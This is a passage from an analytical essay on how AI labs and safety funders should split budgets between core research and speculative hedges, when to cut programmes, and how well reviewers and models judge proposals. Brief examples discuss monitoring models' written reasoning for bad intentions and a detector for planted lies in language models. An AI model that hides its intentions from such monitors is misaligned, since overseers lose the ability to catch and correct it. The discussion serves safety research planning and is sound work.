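This rule protects OpenAI's core programme of long-range research from short-term demands. But Pachocki also asks whether OpenAI understands a method and expects it to scale. An untested hedge will often fail that test, so it could easily be one of the smaller projects that lose chips. A lab that wants hedges therefore needs a second reserve for them, with different entry criteria.

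### The case against

One objection to a fixed share is that it ignores marginal returns. A lab may have a dozen promising long shots one year and two the next. In a lean year, managers who must spend the reserve by December will fund weak projects to use it up. In a good year, they may treat 10 percent as the limit and turn down a long shot that deserved the money more than the core programme did.

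People can also meet a percentage target by relabelling existing work. In 2007 Google's founders were still debating how to classify Gmail and Docs, which they counted in the 20 percent for related businesses. Moving those products into the core would have changed the reported split without changing anyone's work. In an AI lab, a team that tunes the current model could describe its work as a search for new training methods.

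A percentage works especially badly for small funders. Ten percent of a $2 million budget is $200,000 a year, which may not be enough for one speculative team. Such a funder would do better to save the money for several years or give one speculative project a large part of a single year's budget.

How much these problems matter depends on the cost of getting the share wrong, which is often small. Take the earlier example with square-root returns, where the core programme has three times the weight of the hedge and the hedge should get 10 percent:

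| Hedge's share | Loss, as a share of the total budget |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 0% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 20% |

Giving speculative work half of its ideal share avoids nine-tenths of the loss from giving it nothing. This suggests guaranteeing about half of what the lab thinks it should get and letting projects compete for the rest. If the lab's best guess is 20 percent, it could guarantee 10 percent, carry over anything unspent, and let the core programme borrow chips if it returns them by a fixed date. Guaranteeing 10 percent instead of 20 would also give people less reason to relabel their projects as speculative, but it wouldn't be enough for a programme with a large minimum size.

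### What should move the share up or down

None of the percentages in use has good evidence behind it, so a lab has to start from its own estimates and adjust them. Most of the adjustments are straightforward, but the effect of trial costs is less obvious. If testing a new idea becomes ten times cheaper, a lab could run the same tests for a tenth of the money or ten times as many for the same money.

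The better choice depends on how quickly returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, the two effects cancel out and the hedge's share in the example stays at 25 percent. With square-root returns, its share should rise from 10 to 53 percent, because the extra tests are still worth a lot. This assumes that the core programme's costs stay the same. If AI agents make core research cheaper too, the share should change much less.

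| | Raise the speculative share if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | A success would be useful for many years | The work will probably stop mattering before anyone can use a success |
| Confidence in the core programme | It relies on a doubtful assumption, and some projects would still work if that assumption failed | It keeps improving as spending rises, and the alternatives share its assumptions |
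| Cost of a trial | Small tests are cheap and reliable, and there are many good ideas left to test | Only a very large run would show whether an idea works |
| Willingness to stop | The lab has closed failing projects on their review dates | The lab usually finishes whatever it starts |

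## How do other labs' and funders' budgets change the answer?

A programme's marginal return depends on how much all funders spend on it. Suppose a funder has $10 million to divide between research areas A and B, A is three times as important, and returns are logarithmic. If nobody else funded either area, the funder would equalise marginal returns by spending $7.5 million on A and $2.5 million on B. But other funders already spend $40 million on A and $2 million on B.

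The next million adds 3/40, or 0.075, in A and 1/2, or 0.5, in B. Even after the funder has put all $10 million into B, the marginal return there is 1/12, or 0.083, which is still higher than in A. B should therefore get everything:

| How the funder divides $10 million | Gain in A | Gain in B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| $7.5 million to A, $2.5 million to B | 0.52 | 0.81 | 1.33 |
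| Everything to B | 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The best split again depends on the returns curve. With square-root returns, extra money in A loses its value more slowly, so the funder should give A $6.8 million and B $3.2 million.

### How other funders react

Last year's budgets are only a guide to counterfactual funding, the money that others would put into a programme if a given funder did not. Suppose a foundation pays $1 million for a safety project that another foundation would otherwise have funded. The project gains nothing, but the gift frees the second foundation to spend its $1 million on its next-best project. If a lab would have paid instead, it might spend the money it saves on chips for its next model. A safety funder should therefore worry more about replacing a lab's money than about replacing another safety funder's.

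Funders who think this way can end up waiting for each other. Suppose two foundations both think a $1 million project would do as much good as $3 million of their usual grants. Each would rather the other paid. If they don't talk, the equilibrium in which both act alike is for each to pay with a probability of two-thirds. Waiting then has an expected benefit of $2 million, the same as the net benefit of paying $1 million to get $3 million of good. The chance that neither pays is one in nine. With ten such foundations, each pays less often, and the chance that nobody pays rises to about 30 percent.

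They can also all rush to the same gap. Imagine that five funders, each with $10 million, look at areas A and B at the same time:

| What the five funders do | Total in A | Total in B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives everything to B | $40 million | $52 million | 3.3 |
| Each ignores the others and splits 75/25 | $77.5 million | $14.5 million | 4.0 |
| They plan together | $69 million | $23 million | 4.1 |

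In this example, funders who ignore the rest of the field do better than funders who all spot the same neglected area and fund it. They can avoid this problem by deciding in turn and announcing each decision. The first funder gives everything to B, the second gives $3.5 million to B and $6.5 million to A, and the five together reach the best split.

### Rewards for being first

Researchers also choose where to work, and nobody plans their choices centrally. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray images or guess at structures and build models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives an individual chemist the better chance of success, so every rational chemist uses it, and the structure remains unknown.

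Kitcher considered two kinds of curve for how a method's chance of success grows with the number of people using it, n. In one, the first people add the most:

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance with unlimited people and k measures how quickly extra people help. If at most one of the methods can work, the best number of the N chemists to put on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

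With 100 chemists, a p of 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and a k of 0.05 (all invented), the results are:

| How chemists choose | X-rays | Models | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the better method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Everyone wants personal credit | 72 | 28 | 81% |
| The split that is best for the community | 57 | 43 | 83% |

With fewer than about 14 chemists, all of them should use X-rays. A small field has more reason to concentrate than a large one.

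The middle row follows from the priority rule, the custom in science that whoever makes a discovery first gets nearly all the credit. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) explains that credit-seekers want both a method that is likely to work and few rivals, so some choose the less promising method. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) argues that the rule is especially good at allocating resources among research programmes, and that this explains why science has it.

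The blog post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* questions whether truth-seekers would crowd into the same approach, since a neglected one offers discoveries that nobody else will make. In Kitcher's model, too, chemists who cared about the community's success and knew where everyone else was working would choose the 57/43 split without credit as an incentive.

The priority rule also has a drawback that the model leaves out. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that the rule systematically discourages replication, because the second person to get a result gets little credit. This seems especially harmful in safety research, where a lab may rely on a monitoring method that only its inventors have tested.

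Weisberg points out that everybody in these models has to know what everybody else is doing. AI labs keep much of their research secret, so a newcomer may not see that 72 people have already chosen X-rays.

### Competition crowds the most promising problems

In the example, rewarding chemists with credit works much better than sending them all to the best method, but it still puts 15 too many on X-rays. The 72nd chemist on X-rays has a 0.81 percent chance of getting the credit but adds only 0.08 percentage points to the community's chance of success. Most of that chemist's chance of credit comes from reducing the chances of the other 71. The same chemist would have added 0.36 points by building models.

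Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021) shows that the same thing happens when companies compete. Companies keep entering a research area until the average return per researcher is the same in every area, but the best allocation equalises marginal returns. In their model, this sends too many researchers to "hot" areas, those with high expected returns per researcher. A hot area need not be ambitious, because small, easy improvements can also have high returns.

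Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. One researcher has a 3/8 chance of solving a problem in a given period, and two working together have a 1/2 chance. With one period, putting both on the valuable problem and splitting them have the same expected value, 1.5. With two periods, splitting them in the first is slightly better, 2.55 against 2.50, partly because the valuable problem can still be solved in the second period if it isn't solved in the first. But a researcher who moved to the lesser problem would cut their own expected reward from 1.25 to 0.90, so both stay on the valuable one.

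Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate that in a simple version of their model, where nobody changes area, the best allocation can produce up to about 20 percent more value than competition does. They think the loss from competition can be far larger when researchers move on after each discovery, because competitors rush to solve good problems too early and then use up resources switching to new ones. The loss also depends on how the chance of discovery grows with the number of researchers. If the chance is proportional to that number raised to a fixed power, the simple version has no crowding problem.

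Patents don't help, because they reward solutions but don't give anyone the exclusive right to work on an open problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest grants, prizes and other subsidies for less profitable or less feasible research. This is a good argument for outside funders to pay for hedges that labs neglect.

Other economists have found different effects. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) found that stronger competition increases the variety of projects firms develop, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. Letina studied different approaches to one innovation, whereas Hopenhayn and Squintani studied the choice between innovations, so both could be right. For example, AI labs might all crowd into coding agents and still try many ways to build them. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) agrees with Hopenhayn and Squintani that firms race towards easy projects,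 but adds that firms also take on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value.

These models are all theoretical, and crowding is worst in the one with many small competitors. A lab that employed half the researchers in an area would have more reason to hold back, since it would mostly be crowding its own staff.

### Start-ups as outside hedges

Investors now fund a lot of research into alternatives to large language models. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several start-ups that raised money in 2026. Many of them work on world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

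| Start-up | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models that predict an abstract summary of a scene instead of every pixel | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning from experience, without imitating human data | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | World models that generate interactive scenes | $1 billion |
| Odyssey | General-purpose world models | $310 million |
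| Unreasonable Labs | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

Together they raised about $3.3 billion, roughly what Josh You estimates Anthropic spent on compute in a single month of the third quarter. That funds a lot of exploration that large labs don't have to pay for, but it is still small compared with what the labs spend on the main approach.

The total is also a poor measure of how much of this work is a hedge. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that "In six months, every company will call itself a world model" to raise funding. Some of the start-ups also share assumptions with the labs. Odyssey's chief executive compares today's world models to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and Transformer reports that a leap in performance like the one that followed GPT-2 would take much more data. If scaling stopped working and AI progress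 stalled as a result, these companies could well stall too. Unreasonable Labs needs language models as a component. Ineffable Intelligence seems to depend least on human data, though learning by trial and error can take an enormous amount of experience.

### Can a large lab copy the winner?

A large lab might drop its own hedges, wait for a start-up to succeed and then copy the method or hire the people. Suppose a new method would be worth $20 billion to the lab, and an in-house project has a 10 percent chance of finding it. If nobody else is looking, the project is worth $2 billion. Now suppose outsiders have a 20 percent chance of finding it, and copying them would leave the lab $4 billion worse off than finding it first.

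If the lab's search and the outsiders' searches are independent, the in-house project is still worth about $1.7 billion, because outsiders will usually fail when it succeeds. If outsiders would succeed in every case where the lab would, the project is worth only $0.4 billion. Start-ups can therefore replace a lab's own hedge only if they are trying much the same thing and copying is cheap.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives some evidence on whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by copying them. A small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Their system scored about 80 percent on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for the original. Several labs released reasoning models within months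 of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less training compute.

Even so, Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A lab that understood a rival's method instantly would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and it would have to run experiments to find out what works. MiniMax and Z.ai, which could copy a great deal, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Training on a rival model's outputs can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but the lab usually still has to set up its own reinforcement learning.

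A large lab copying a start-up is in a better position because it already has the chips. Epoch AI notes that labs with plenty of compute can also copy labs with less, especially if the smaller labs publish their models. The large lab would still face a delay, which could hurt it in a close race. It would also need people who understood the alternative well enough to notice that it had started to work.

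Hiring can supply those people. Meta hired Tim Brooks, who was leading Google DeepMind's work on world models, and OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper behind today's language models, to study new architectures. But researchers also leave labs to start their own companies. Yann LeCun left Meta before launching AMI Labs, and David Silver, who had led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind since 2013, founded Ineffable Intelligence. Founders who have just raised a billion dollars may be hard to hire back, so a lab that lets its dissenters go can't count on rehiring them when it needs them.

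A large lab should probably keep a few people on each alternative it would want to copy, and save its larger hedges for ideas no outsider is trying.

### What labs will pay for in safety

Among the other funders of safety research, the labs have the biggest budgets. Anthropic writes in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps safety and interpretability research inside the company because this work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". An outside funder should expect labs to pay for much of the research that makes products more reliable, though not necessarily as much as would be best for everyone else.

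Labs have much less reason to fund independent checks on themselves, or campaigns for rules that would slow them down. Sometimes they can't usefully do so even if they want to. METR, which evaluates dangerous capabilities, accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder). A donor with no links to a lab can therefore do more for METR than a lab employee with the same amount to give.

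An area that receives little funding can't always use more. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a post about Coefficient Giving's search for new projects, says that funders mostly don't receive promising applications to fill several gaps, including policy work in neglected countries, better specifications of how models should behave, and information security. In the example at the start of this section, B's $2 million might be all that the people in B can use. A funder would then have to find someone to start a project, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals so that staff would have time for that kind of work.

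### Coefficient Giving's case for more funders

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving says it can typically recommend grants to other donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main funding partner.

Good Ventures turns down some excellent opportunities, such as funding certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Policy groups also benefit from having several funders, and many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more.

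Such a match is worth less than it appears, because Good Ventures would otherwise have given its dollar to another grant. If the project does v times as much good per dollar as that grant, the new donor's dollar adds 2v − 1 times as much good as a dollar given to that grant. Matching alone raises the donor's dollar to two to five times its usual value only if v is between 1.5 and 3. If v is 1, the match adds nothing.

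Coefficient Giving also admits that it was slow to recognise that better AI models were raising the returns to technical safety research, and it was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been supporting that work. That is a good reason to have funders who make their own judgements. Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy, which it estimates is about 20 times as large, is less persuasive, because the size of another field doesn't show what the next dollar would do in this one.

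The two-to-five estimate comes from an organisation that was recruiting donors, and it is now out of date. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. As its spending rose, its marginal grant may have become weaker and so easier for other donors to beat, but those donors' best options may also have been funded already. Staff time is still the main limit on Coefficient Giving's work, so a new funder who brings experienced grantmakers would probably add more than one who brings only money.

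### New donors from Anthropic's stock listing

Anthropic's listing in November could change all of these calculations. The company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). If they gave 1 percent of that to AI safety each year, that would be about $1.1 billion, roughly as much as Coefficient Giving is on track to commit to the field in 2026. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at the same price, into a public benefit fund. In October, EconoTimes noted that the company had not said who would oversee the fund or receive the money (*Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026).

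Little of this money is available yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring, and nobody knows how much they will give to AI safety instead of global health, animal welfare or politics. The value could also change a great deal. At the company's February valuation, the founders' pledge was worth only about $38 billion.

Transformer expects alignment research and safety evaluations to attract money from Anthropic employees, but expects little to go to groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. A commenter on Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) made a similar prediction and suggested that people who value interpretability should pay for training now, so that there will be researchers to hire when the money arrives. Other donors could also leave interpretability to Anthropic's staff and fund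 work that those staff are unlikely to support.

Jeff Kaufman argued that donors who expect a surge of money should give before it comes. If funding for an area is going to triple next year, and each year's spending has its own logarithmic returns, a dollar given this year does three times as much good as one given next year. Coefficient Giving is also expanding early, because organisations need time to hire and plan. If the surge never comes, those organisations may be unable to pay the staff they hired. This happened to charities that relied on promised grants from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022.

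A large number of new donors may not bring many independent opinions. Coefficient Giving was already advising more than 20 donors in 2025, and many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as the people who run safety organisations. If the new donors all follow the same advice, they will overlook the same things.

Some research suggests that sharing every opinion can do harm. Weisberg describes simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which scientists tried to work out which of two hypotheses was true. Groups whose members shared results with only two neighbours reached the truth more often than groups in which everyone shared with everyone else, though with ten scientists the fully connected groups were about five times as fast. Funders could get some of both advantages by telling each other early which projects they are considering, to avoid gaps and duplication, but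 keeping their assessments private until every funder has made one.

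## Which programmes should be cut, and by what tests?

Suppose a lab needs to save 10 units of its budget and could take them from any of three programmes (all the numbers are invented):

| Programme | Budget | Value produced | Value lost if the lab removes 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and saturated | 100 | 60 | 2 |
| Small and speculative | 10 | 6 | 6, because it would close |
| Neglected and hard to restart | 20 | 10 | 8, including the cost of a possible restart |

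The lab should take the money from the large programme. The hard part is estimating the last column. The six tests below are ways to do that, and each prevents a common mistake.

### What the last units of spending add

The large and speculative programmes both produce 0.6 units of value per unit of budget, so a lab that compared averages would see no difference between them. But the last 10 units of budget in the large programme add only 2 units of value. On a smooth power curve that fits these figures, the lab could cut 10 units from the large programme eight times before the next cut would lose more value than closing the speculative one. A real programme would probably fall below its minimum size well before that.

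A lab that cuts every programme by the same percentage also ignores how much value the last units of money produce in each. To save 10 units out of 130, the lab would take 7.7 percent from each. If the speculative programme needs its whole budget to produce anything, the lab would lose 6 units of value there to save less than 1 unit of money.

Team leaders know best what the last part of their budget achieves, but they have a reason to mislead. A leader who wants to avoid a cut can offer up the team's most popular project, knowing that nobody will agree to cut it. It is safer to have leaders rank their projects every year, before anyone knows whether a cut is coming.

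### Whether someone else would pay

If the speculative programme has an 80 percent chance of finding another funder, the expected loss from dropping it falls to 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. That is less than the 2 lost in the large programme, so the lab should drop the speculative one. The same holds whenever the chance of finding another funder is above two-thirds.

This treats the rescuer's money as free. If the other funder would otherwise have used it to produce v units of value, then

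expected loss = 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × v

which is more than 2 whenever v is above 1. Another safety funder could probably get more than 1 unit of value from 10 units of money, and in that case the lab should go back to cutting the large programme. If the rescuer is an investor who would otherwise have paid for something unrelated, 1.2 is about right.

The lab can do better still by first asking the other funder to take over the programme. If the funder agrees, the lab loses nothing (still treating the money as free). If not, the lab takes the 10 units from the large programme and loses 2. With an 80 percent chance of agreement, the expected loss is 0.4.

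### Whether the route to a useful result still holds

Every programme needs a route from its work to a result that somebody will use. Monitoring models' written reasoning is useful only if models reason in words, the words reveal bad intentions, the monitor notices them, and developers act on the alarm. If each of these steps has an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the whole route has a 41 percent chance. If new models stop reasoning in words, the chance falls to zero, however much the monitor improves.

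A lab that judges programmes only by their output will keep funding such a monitor. It may also close a programme that has produced little so far, even though no step in its plan has failed.

The lab should write the route down when the programme starts. If that route fails, the team will usually suggest another, which may be good but should have to compete with other new proposals.

### Whether anything else covers the same failure

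Imagine 100 equally likely cases, in 40 of which the core programme fails. The lab has three hedges:

| Hedge | Failures in which it would work | Failures in which only it would work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 |
| B | 7, all of them also covered by A | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

Cutting hedge C would leave three more failures uncovered, while cutting B would leave no more. A lab that ranked the hedges one by one would still cut C, because it has the smallest chance of success. A and B each look nearly redundant, but cutting both would leave eight failures uncovered, so the lab has to recount after every cut.

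### What a restart would cost

Taking 10 units from the neglected programme would reduce its output by 3. The other 5 units of loss in the opening table come from a 25 percent chance that the lab will want the full programme back and have to rebuild it, at a cost equivalent to 20 units of value. A lab that counted only the lost output would think this cut half as harmful as closing the speculative programme.

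A lab can easily give chips back to a programme it has cut, but it can't easily reassemble a team that has scattered. The team's members also know things they never wrote down, such as which experiments failed and why. The lab can test how much depends on them by asking a competent outsider to reproduce the team's latest result from its records. If that takes two weeks, most of the knowledge is written down.

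Labs can also use restart costs as an excuse to keep every programme. If a programme would cost 20 to rebuild and the lab has only a 2 percent chance of wanting it again, the restart cost adds just 0.4 to the expected loss from cutting it.

### Where the people would go

Closing a programme saves its budget, but the lab gains from its researchers only if they do something more useful next. Say five researchers would each add 1 unit of value in another team. If all five move there, the lab gains 5. If three leave for a competitor, the lab gains 2, and the competitor gets three people who know the lab's methods. If all five join a team that already has too many people, the lab might gain almost nothing.

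A safety funder also has to consider how closing a group would affect the field as a whole. The field may lose very little if the staff join another safety organisation, but if they leave safety research, it loses people who took years to train.

### How to write a stopping rule

Applying these tests is harder once people have become attached to a programme, so it helps to agree on a stopping rule at the start. For a team developing a new lie detector for language models, one might read:

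The detector must catch at least half of the planted lies that the existing monitor misses, by 1 June and using no more than 50,000 chip-hours. It may raise false alarms on no more than 1 percent of honest answers. An evaluation team outside the programme will run the test. If the detector fails, funding ends on 1 July and the four researchers join the monitoring team.

The limit on chips stops the team from passing by running a much larger experiment. The limit on false alarms matters because a detector that flags every statement as a lie would catch every lie. Using outside evaluators makes it harder for the team to rerun the test until they get a pass. Naming the researchers' next job makes the rule easier to enforce.

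The test also has to be large enough. With 100 planted lies, a detector that would catch 55 percent in the long run has about a 13 percent chance of catching fewer than 50 and failing. With 1,000 lies, it would almost never fail.

The threshold for continuing a project should depend on the money still to be spent. In the earlier example of a pilot, finishing the project cost 9 and a good project was worth 150, so the lab should continue only if the chance of success is above 9/150, or 6 percent. A good pilot result raised the chance from 5 to about 30 percent, so the lab should continue. A bad one lowered it to about 1 percent, so the lab should stop. The cost of the pilot doesn't affect the threshold, because the lab has already spent that money. For the same reason, a project that was a poor bet at the start can be worth finishing if it needs only a little more money.

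Some rules will turn out to be wrong, for instance if a new model makes a failed method work. A lab can allow for this by letting someone outside the team grant one extension, provided they name a new fact that would have changed the rule if people had known it at the start.

### Why people break stopping rules

One reason is that each extension looks cheap. Suppose a project costs 1 a month and a breakthrough would be worth 40. At the start, the project is equally likely to have a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough every month or to have no chance at all. The first month therefore has a 5 percent chance of success and an expected value of 2, so it is worth paying for. But every failed month makes it more likely that the project can't work. After 11 failures, another month has an expected value of 0.96, just below its cost, so the lab should stop. If the team still claims a 5 percent chance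 every month, the expected value will never appear to fall below the cost.

People also have something to lose when a programme is cut. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002, comparing mature companies with early-stage firms that had only one or two drugs in development. A Phase I trial mainly tests a drug's safety in a few patients, Phase II tests whether it works, and Phase III repeats the test on a much larger scale.

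| | Early-stage firms | Mature firms |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 61.4% | 45.3% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 6% | 12% |
| Drugs that moved from Phase II to Phase III within three years | 13.6% | 34.9% |

Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a simple model. Shareholders would want a Phase II trial to go ahead if

p × X − I ≥ A

where p is the trial's chance of success, X is what the drug would then be worth, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the firm could get for the drug by stopping now. The managers add a private benefit, b, to the left-hand side. This could be the value of keeping their jobs or of using expertise that is specific to the drug. It could also be plain overoptimism. If a $24 million trial has a 10 percent chance of leading to a drug worth $200 million, it loses $4 million on average. Managers who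 would give up $5 million to keep the firm going will run it anyway, even if they know the odds.

Decision-makers in a mature company have other drugs to choose from and less reason to favour any one of them. The difference between early-stage and mature companies is larger when the early-stage firm has more cash. Early-stage firms with big reserves took 75.6 percent of their drugs into Phase II, but only one of those 31 drugs went on to Phase III. Early-stage firms with little cash, which would have had to persuade outside investors, were only slightly more likely to go ahead than mature companies.

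Reluctance to stop can't be the whole explanation, though. Multiplying the rates in the table suggests that about 8 percent of the early-stage firms' drugs got from Phase I to Phase III, compared with 16 percent for mature firms. If the two groups had differed only in their willingness to stop, the early-stage firms should have got at least as large a share through. They probably also had worse drugs, ran their trials less well or had trouble paying for Phase III. Large companies may also be slow to stop. York University describes research from its business school suggesting that drug companies spend too long on early projects that show few signs of succeeding.

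An AI safety group with a single research agenda is in much the same position as a firm with a single drug. Its funder shouldn't rely on the group's view of whether to continue, and could pay in stages. A large lab has an advantage because it can promise people another job before asking them whether their project has failed.

### Do explicit criteria help?

The drug company AstraZeneca rewrote its research strategy in 2011, when its productivity was below the industry average. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes how the company reviewed its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and identified five technical factors behind success: the right target in the body, the right tissue, the right safety, the right patients and the right commercial potential. AstraZeneca also tried to create a culture of "truth seeking", with decisions based on more rigorous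 and quantitative evidence.

The share of the company's candidate drugs that made it through Phase III rose from 4 percent in 2005 to 2010 to 19 percent in 2012 to 2016. This cut the number of candidates needed for each success from 25 to about five.

That is a large improvement, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of it came from the criteria. AstraZeneca changed its laboratory methods at the same time, and companies often improve after an unusually bad period anyway. It could also have raised its success rate by choosing easier projects. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that the data cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, and that novel biology would be a better test.

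*Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) linked drug candidates to chemically similar drugs that came later, and found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successes. But incremental candidates are easier to evaluate, so an AI lab that demands the same strength of evidence from every programme will tend to cut the speculative ones it could learn most from. It would be fairer to judge a novel programme by whether its next experiment will settle an important question, and by what other teams would learn from the answer.

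### How well can reviewers rank programmes?

All of these tests depend on somebody's judgement, and the largest body of evidence on such judgements comes from the NIH. Its reviewers give each application a percentile score, where lower is better. Across more than 130,000 grants funded from 1980 to 2008, a score about ten points worse was associated with roughly 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer papers. This held after controlling for the applicant's record, so the reviewers evidently saw something in the proposals that the record didn't show.

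But budgets are now so tight that most of the difficult choices are among good applications. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) examined only the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better. Within this group, scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half would have a better score than one picked at random from the less-cited half only 54 percent of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 percent led to no citations.

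The two results are compatible. In the full data, the average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Fifteen percent of that average is about 44 citations. A difference of 44 is useful to an agency that chooses thousands of grants, but it is tiny compared with the luck involved in any one of them. A research head who has to close one of two decent programmes is making a single choice, so luck can easily outweigh a difference of that size.

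Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could simply identify the top 20 percent and then choose among them by lottery or according to the agency's priorities. A lab making cuts could use reviewers to find programmes with serious flaws, then choose among the rest by whether someone else would fund them, what other work covers the same failure and how much a restart would cost. These are all easier to check than future success.

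How a lab combines reviewers' scores also matters. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that funding agencies typically average them, although novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. A programme with scores of 9, 9, 2 and 2 averages 5.5 and would lose to one with four 6s. Before cutting it, the lab should find out why two reviewers rated it so highly.

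### Judging safety proposals

Safety research may be even harder to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

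Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, agreement was 68 percent for judgements the researcher felt strongly confident about. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs where a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with those choices 77 percent of the time. These were fairly clear cases, and programmes near a lab's cutoff will usually differ by less.

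The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time at maximum reasoning effort and 48 percent at low effort. The other models did no better than chance. Swapping the order of the two proposals also shifted the probabilities the models gave by up to 25 percentage points, so anyone who asks a model which programme to cut should at least ask twice, once in each order.

Both the people and the models had little information to judge by. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and thought this was too little time to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would work, so the study measures agreement between people, and experienced researchers could agree 77 percent of the time and still be wrong.

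The discussions are probably the most useful part for a lab. Baig and colleagues analysed the transcripts and found that 17 percent of disagreements came from somebody misreading the proposal and 9 percent from not knowing about earlier work. A short conversation can resolve these. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. A small experiment might settle some of those. In 21 percent, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success, so a research head has to choose the weights.

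Models do much better once somebody has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared how efficiently models and human experts used experiments on eight research tasks. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human attempts. A lab could therefore let a model plan the decisive experiment for a doubtful programme and leave people to decide whether to close it.

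*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals written by AI agents with what researchers in the same areas published the following year. The agents matched the broad directions of the published work but did far worse on concrete approaches. This is weaker evidence about judgement, since a valuable hedge is often something the rest of the field isn't doing.

### Shrinking, pausing and closing

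| | Suits a programme that | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | Is saturated but still produces useful results | It falls below its minimum size |
| Pausing | Is waiting for a better model, a tool or more chips | The people leave and the pause becomes a closure |
| Closing | No longer has a route to a useful result | The lab needs it later and has to start again |

Shrinking a large programme is usually right, because the lab keeps the first part of the spending, which produces most of the value. It is often wrong for a small programme, since halving the budget of a team of four may leave two people who spend their time applying for more money. Managers like shrinking programmes because nobody has to announce a failure, so a lab can end up with many that are too small to succeed.

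A pause preserves a programme only if somebody maintains its knowledge. In the neglected programme from the opening example, the expected cost of rebuilding was 5 units of value. If keeping one researcher there cost the equivalent of 1 unit a year and made rebuilding unnecessary, it would be worth doing for up to five years. The lab should also write down what would end the pause, such as a model becoming able to run a certain experiment without help. Otherwise nobody will be responsible for noticing when to restart the programme.

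Closing a programme, unlike shrinking it, frees the attention of the senior person who supervises it. For a lab short of senior researchers, this can be worth more than the programme's budget. The team should record its failed experiments before it breaks up.

### Exit grants

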